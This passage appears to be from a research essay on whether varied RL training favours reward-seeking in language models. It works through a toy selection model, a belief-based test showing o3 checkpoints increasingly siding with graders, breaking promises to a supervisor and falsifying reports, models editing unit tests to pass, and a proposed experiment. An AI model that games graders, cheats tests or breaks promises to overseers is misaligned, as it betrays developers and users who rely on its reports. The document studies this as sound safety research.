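where $\mathrm{logit}\,u = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$. The first line makes reward-seeking more common when it earns more than local habits, that is, when there is a positive skill gap $s_j - h_j$. The other two lines improve each skill in proportion to how often the model uses it. The constants $\alpha$ are learnabilities, which set how fast each quantity responds to training.

$C_{ij}$ is the transfer from environment $j$ to environment $i$. It equals 1 when $i = j$ and falls as the two environments become less alike. Reward-seeking and the skills can transfer over different ranges, so thinking about the grader might carry over to a distant environment where knowledge of hotel menus is useless.

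With a single environment there is no transfer, but reward-seeking can still prevail over local habits in two ways. It may start out more skilled and become common before local habits match its skill, or it may start with no advantage but improve fast enough to gain one soon. Otherwise, local skill approaches a perfect score first, the skill gap closes, and reward-seeking stops becoming more common.

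### Few environments, many environments and copies

This example uses invented numbers and assumes for simplicity that reward-seeking always earns full reward when the model tries it ($s = 1$). At first, the model tries it in 1% of attempts, and its local skill is 50%. The learnabilities are equal, and training stops when the average reward reaches 99%.

With $N$ equally similar environments, the outcome depends on how much faster training pushes reward-seeking than local skill once transfer is included:

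$$\rho = \frac{1 + (N-1)c_p}{1+(N-1)c_h}.$$

Here $c_p$ is the transfer of reward-seeking between any two environments and $c_h$ is the transfer of local skill. Dividing the first equation of the model by the third and integrating gives

$$F(p_{\text{end}}) - F(p_{\text{start}}) = \rho\,\big[F(h_{\text{end}}) - F(h_{\text{start}})\big], \qquad F(u) = \ln\tfrac{u}{1-u} - \tfrac{1}{u}.$$

| Training set | $c_p$ | $c_h$ | Reward-seeking attempts at the end |
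|---|---|---|---|
| 1 environment | – | – | 1.1% |
| 10 distinct environments | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4% |
| 100 distinct environments | 0.5 | 0 | 95% |
| 100 exact copies of one environment | 1 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 100 variants of one template | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 100 environments with slight transfer of local skill | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.9% |

With 10 distinct environments, the model masters each one through local habits before reward-seeking becomes common. With 100, training in the other 99 environments also strengthens reward-seeking in each one, while each local skill is learned only in its own environment. Reward-seeking grows faster as it becomes more common, and it takes over while local skill is still at about 80%.

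The copies behave differently because practice on one is practice on all of them. Training on the other 99 improves local skill as much as it improves reward-seeking, so $\rho$ stays at 1. One hundred copies are equivalent to one environment with 100 times as much training. Variants of a template are almost copies, so a large environment count made up of them gives little reason to expect reward-seeking, at least in this model. $N$ is therefore closer to an effective number of environments than to the advertised total.

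The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. If winning means more than half of attempts, the critical diversity in the example is 42. If the model initially reasons about reward in 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, it rises to 412. This fits the post's finding that a log-log plot of critical diversity against the starting probability is roughly a straight line.

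The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in skills, learnabilities and starting probabilities. It places them at random points in spaces of 4 or 100 dimensions and makes transfer depend on the distance between them. Reward-seeking again increased with the number of environments, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than direct skills. The slopes of the lines were similar across the spaces, but their heights mean little because the simulation rescaled the distances to keep the critical diversity within a convenient range.

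### Diversity with a fixed amount of training

*Physics of RL* trains on all environments in parallel, so 100 environments come with 100 times as much training as one. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it, so in the example with 100 distinct environments, each would get 1% of the training steps. Each local skill would get 1% of the practice it would have had alone, while reward-seeking in each environment would still get about 50%, nearly all of it through transfer. The ratio $\rho$ is the same as before, but training might end before either strategy dominates.

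Measuring such training pressures directly would help to test the argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring what makes a trait more or less common during training. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and tested it on several training pipelines and models. They hope it will give people a common way to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and help developers remove the causes of misaligned traits.

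### Where the argument could fail

The equations in *Physics of RL* aren't specific to reward. The probability $p$ could also be how often an agent reads error messages carefully, which isn't a goal, or, as the post notes, how often it seeks power as a means to other ends. The selection argument therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to favour general patterns, but which ones it favours depends on how much each one helps and how common it was at the start.

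Some of the competing patterns are general goals that developers would welcome. An agent that tries to do what the user wants can also succeed in every environment with an accurate grader. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines what happens when two strategies earn the same reward. If their probabilities are $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, their reward is $r$ and the average reward is $\bar r$, then

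$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (r-\bar r)(\pi_1-\pi_2).$$

The strategy that starts out more common becomes even more common, because training samples it more often. Geodesic applies this result to aligned and misaligned motives that produce identical behaviour in training. In that case, the starting balance between the motives determines which one the agent ends up with.

This changes when the rewards are unequal. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds 80% of the time and cheating always succeeds. A model that starts out rarely cheating learns honest work first, but moves to cheating with enough training. The post considers only one task, so the effect of varied tasks remains open. If its result carries over to them, adding environments with graders that are easy to cheat would favour reward-seeking over an existing wish to help the user, but adding environments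 with accurate graders would not.

An agent with local drives may also learn faster than one with general drives. A commenter on *Physics of RL* finds it quite plausible that a motive tied to one context makes the best strategies in that context easier to notice and learn. For example, an agent that cares about clean code may find a good fix sooner than one that first has to work out what the tests reward. In the numerical example, doubling the learnability of local skill raises the critical diversity from 42 to 84.

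Another commenter wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn, which could favour either reward-seeking or local skills. One general strategy might be easier to learn than 100 local skills, but if reward-seeking only works for an agent that already has the local skill, learning to reason about reward as well is wasted effort. The post assumes that getting better without reward-seeking does not improve the reward-seeking skill, and it describes this assumption as probably unrealistic. A footnote suggests a version in which local skill does help reward-seeking, which would make it easier for reward-seeking to win.

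The assumption about transfer matters most. The post's clearest scaling results come from a case in which reward-seeking transfers well and local skill hardly transfers at all. In the last row of the example's table, reward-seeking wins only if $\rho$ reaches about 21. As environments are added, $\rho$ approaches $c_p/c_h$, so if local skill transfers at more than about 2.4%, reward-seeking can't win with any number of environments. Xi and colleagues' larger model gained 3.4 points in other environments for every 41.5 in the one it trained on, or about 8%. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, transfer was negative in all 12 cases. Neither study separated local skill from reasoning about the grader, so $c_h$ can't be estimated from these results, but they make it hard to take any particular value for granted.

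The post proposes an experiment to measure the missing quantities. Researchers would choose environments in which reasoning about reward helps a language model, then fine-tune the model to reason this way often enough for a small training run to reinforce it. They would train on each environment alone to measure how far the skills and the reasoning carry over to the others. They would then train on increasingly large sets of environments and check whether reward-seeking takes over from lower starting levels, as the toy model predicts. Starting conditions may matter in ordinary training too, since *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

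## Evidence on which kinds of variety shape an agent's goals

CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of every level, still provides the clearest experiment on how variety affects an agent's goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained on many such levels ran to the end instead of aiming for the coin.

The researchers then trained more agents, each with a different share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. They tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted two kinds of failure: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end without the coin. The second kind became less common as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins increased.

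### More levels or moved coins

Suppose two agents are equally skilled, but one always collects the coin and the other always runs to the end of the level. If running to the end misses the coin in a share $q$ of the levels, the first agent earns an average reward of 1 and the second earns $1-q$. When the coin is always at the end, $q$ is 0 and both agents earn the same reward, whether there are 1,000 levels or 100,000. The reward then doesn't favor either goal, so which one an agent learns depends on which is easier to learn.

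If running to the end misses the coin in 2% of levels, the coin-collector earns 0.02 more on average. This advantage is small but always favours the same goal. A coin on the direct route to the end adds nothing to $q$, because both agents pick it up.

Under He and colleagues' definitions, moving a coin changes only the content of a level. In their scaling study, varying content improved success less than any other kind of variety did. A developer who chose environments based on their exponents could therefore leave out the one change that separates the two goals.

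### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Moving the coin works because an agent that just runs to the end then fails in some levels. Developers can't create such failures for a reward-seeker that always predicts its grader correctly. Suppose the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended in a share $e$ of tasks. The reward-seeker earns 1, while an equally skilled agent that always does what the developers intended earns $1-e$. More accurate graders bring $e$ closer to 0, but they can't give the intended goal an advantage over reward-seeking.

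Telling a model in the prompt what the grader rewards is an unreliable way to test for reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number and returned 4 when a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. But when GPT-5.5 faced a conflict between a grader and a user, it treated this as a test and sided with the user, which may be what it expected the evaluator to want.

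Højmark and colleagues instead changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For example, one copy of a model learned that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that mostly use single quotation marks, the measure is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{grader: single, users: double}) - \mathrm{logit}\,R(\text{grader: double, users: single}).$$

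A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logit scale makes it possible to compare a style the model already uses almost always with one it uses about half the time.

The documents need to describe two opposing preferences because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style, although the documents didn't mention the leadership's wishes.

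### Results from the o3 run

The researchers tested four checkpoints from a single o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The parties form six pairs, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each checkpoint for every combination of pair, direction and style. This made 36 copies per checkpoint, or 144 in all. They then measured coding style on 14 evaluations.

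The average gap in the grader's favour across the evaluations grew against all three other parties from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to everything in the documents.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the Broken Promises task, but results were mixed on programming exercises in a realistic agentic setting. Højmark and colleagues suggest that models may recall the documents less often in some environments. The test may therefore work least well in the environments most like those that developers sell and count for agentic training.

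The researchers also tested honesty, using only the earliest and latest checkpoints. In Broken Promises, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

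| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logit scale, the difference grows from about 0.7 for the early checkpoint to 4.2 for the late one. After reading the documents about completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, which is close to its rate before reading any documents, so those documents had little effect on it. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, making a model that usually broke its promise keep it. In a second test, where the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, the difference was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

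To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training. A bias towards the grader in the documents could make every gap too large, but it wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew during the o3 run.

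### Why the rise does not show that diversity was the cause

The o3 result is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one training run, but we can infer little from it about whether the variety of environments caused the increase, because the researchers had no second run with the same compute and a narrower mix of environments. As training continued, the model also had more practice, became more capable and probably learned more about how graders work, all of which could also have contributed. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become more common even with a single environment, so the increase is consistent with the diversity argument but could have other explanations.

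Højmark and colleagues tested whether the trend arose because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained it. These checks help establish that reward-seeking rose, but they don't identify the cause.

More training on the same data can change behaviour related to reward-seeking. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, that share the same training data at every stage. The second had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested. A model can notice a test without seeking reward, but a reward-seeker needs some idea of when a grader is present.

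There is also direct evidence that training in a single domain can increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. For one coding style on short Python problems, Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Every training task was a coding task with unit tests, so wide coverage of domains and grader types can't have caused the increase.

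The cause may instead be how often a model notices that the reward and the developer's intention conflict. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Højmark's team, suggests that each time a model notices such a conflict, training reinforces putting the reward first. If so, a small collection of coding tasks with faulty tests could produce more reward-seeking than a varied collection with accurate graders.

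### The null result on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji ran the same kind of test on Olmo 3, an open model, for an AI safety course project. The test compared checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and vigji did not find the effect seen in o3. The code, documents and all evaluation outputs are public.

We can't compare the two training mixes, because OpenAI hasn't published a similar breakdown for o3. Olmo 3 Think's mix covers only four domains, and each task requires a single response. If o3's mix covered many more domains and included long tasks with tools, the contrast would fit the idea that diversity increases reward-seeking, but it would also fit several other explanations.

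Olmo 3 is almost certainly smaller than o3 and may have learned less about how AI companies grade models, which would limit its ability to tailor its behavior to its grader.

OpenAI may have used far more reinforcement learning on o3, or more tasks whose graders an agent could cheat. Olmo 3 also went through other training stages before reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that training on preferences between pairs of responses nearly eliminated remarks about being tested, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common again. A similar stage could have reduced reward-seeking before the Olmo test began.

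vigji released adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged, whereas Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's weights. They warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor setup, since they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Models often recalled the invented facts when asked directly but not during a task.

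The null result would be strong evidence about Olmo 3 if the same documents produced a large gap in an Olmo model deliberately trained to please its grader. Otherwise, it mainly shows that we shouldn't assume every reinforcement learning run has the effect found in o3.

### Training beneficial traits in one domain

In the OpenAI study *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of domain more directly, though for a different kind of general trait. They wrote conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. In one, a user wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots just to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids the update if possible and otherwise limits it to a few robots.

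One model trained on an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with 5% replaced by these conversations, and a second trained with the same compute on only the ordinary mix. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. One of the improvements was a reduction in deceptive tool use, although the added conversations didn't explicitly train good behaviour with tools.

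Jagadeesh and colleagues then limited the added 5% to conversations about health. They report that this model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on code and of deception in written reasoning. When they instead left out all health and science conversations, the model improved on 10 evaluations of physical and mental health.

If a trait transfers almost completely between domains, training in one domain is nearly as good as training in many. In the toy model, environments with full transfer behave like copies of each other. A large language model's pretraining text already describes honest and dishonest people in many walks of life, so a small amount of further training may strengthen a tendency that the model can already apply widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues compare their result with earlier findings that training on bad medical advice or insecure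 code made models misbehave in unrelated settings.

The study provides limited evidence about breadth for two reasons. First, the other 95% of training was the standard mix, which may itself have been varied and could have helped the trait spread. Repeating the experiment with a narrow background mix would test this. Second, the 17 improvements for the health-only model can't be compared directly with the 44 for the model trained on all 12 domains, because some of the 53 evaluations are about health. The study therefore shows that training on one domain can be enough for some transfer, but it doesn't rule out a further benefit from adding more domains.

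It is also unclear whether the model acquired a goal. A model that seeks reward and has learned that graders reward honesty would also do better on honesty tests. The lower rate of cheating on code makes this explanation less likely, but a reward-seeking model might also avoid cheating when it recognizes that it is being tested for cheating.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the improvements would persist under harmful prompts and further training. Prompts asking the model to play a harmful character affected it less than they affected the comparison model, while prompts for helpful medical answers worked equally well on both. Further training on bad medical advice also did much less damage to the model's behaviour outside health than to the comparison model's. However, the comparison model in this last test had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers can't tell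 how much of the resistance came from the beneficial traits.

### Cheating that spread between coding environments

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments whose graders the models could cheat. Both models learned to cheat, including in held-out environments with a different structure. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and both models sought reward more often than before training. These may be the models that Redwood Research supplied to Højmark and colleagues, because the base models and training method are the same. If so, the two studies support each other less than two independent experiments would.

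These models did not become broadly misaligned, unlike models in some earlier studies. Yudelson and Ivanov see two possible explanations. The models may have learned to seek apparent success, which doesn't require a wish to cause harm, or they may have learned something that applies only to tasks like those they trained on. The results fit both explanations, and some still confuse the researchers.

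A difference in breadth might explain why training on health conversations had wider effects than training on code, but so might two other differences. The health conversations rewarded traits that people recognize as good in almost any setting, while cheating on a unit test is less clearly a sign of bad character, particularly if a model treats the test as a puzzle. The added health data was also a small part of a larger mix, whereas the coding models trained on tasks they could cheat on.

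Training a model on coding tasks can change its behaviour elsewhere. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic result in which learning to cheat led to wider misbehaviour. Their open models reliably learned to cheat, and misalignment appeared on some evaluations but not on others. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that had first trained on synthetic documents was among the most misaligned. Runs that used prompts instead of documents produced more extreme examples of misalignment, but a lower overall rate than some of the document runs. How a model comes to understand cheating may therefore matter as much as the number of environments it cheats in.

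Testing the trained models on tasks outside coding could distinguish the two explanations. For example, they could be asked to write a legal memo that a judge model scores against a flawed rubric. If the models exploited the rubric, they would have learned something broader than how to tamper with tests. Comparing them with a control model that has the same skills but no training in cheating would show how many of these exploits are ordinary mistakes.

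### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the diversity of training at fixed compute and then measured both success and goals. Such an experiment would test the toy model's prediction in *Physics of RL* that more varied training can favour reward-seeking. It could build on He and colleagues' comparison of training pools of 64 environments each.

1. Build a baseline pool of 64 environments that are as similar as possible on all six dimensions: domain, tools, grader type, dynamics, horizon and success criterion.
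2. Build six more pools of 64, each of which varies one dimension and keeps the others as close to the baseline as possible.
3. Train three copies of the same starting model on each pool, with equal compute and different random seeds. This gives 21 trained models.
4. Measure each model's success in held-out environments, then use opposed beliefs to test whether it sides with the grader or the user.
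5. Give each model tasks in which the outcome it usually pursued in training differs from what the instructions request, like a level with a moved coin.

With one pair of parties, three coding styles and two directions, the belief test needs six extra training runs per model, or 126 in all. That is fewer than the 144 that Højmark and colleagues ran for o3, but it excludes the 21 main training runs.

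Every pool should have the same share of tasks that an agent can pass by cheating. A pool with six types of grader could easily contain more faulty graders than a pool with one, and those faults alone might increase reward-seeking. The researchers should also compare checkpoints with equal success rates, because a more capable model may be better at using what it has learned about its grader.

The starting model may be the hardest choice. He and colleagues worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters, a size that keeps 21 training runs affordable. But models that small may have learned too little about graders to show the effect, a real concern given the null result on Olmo 3. Before paying for the full set of runs, researchers could run a pilot that deliberately trains the starting model to please its grader and checks that the belief test detects the change.
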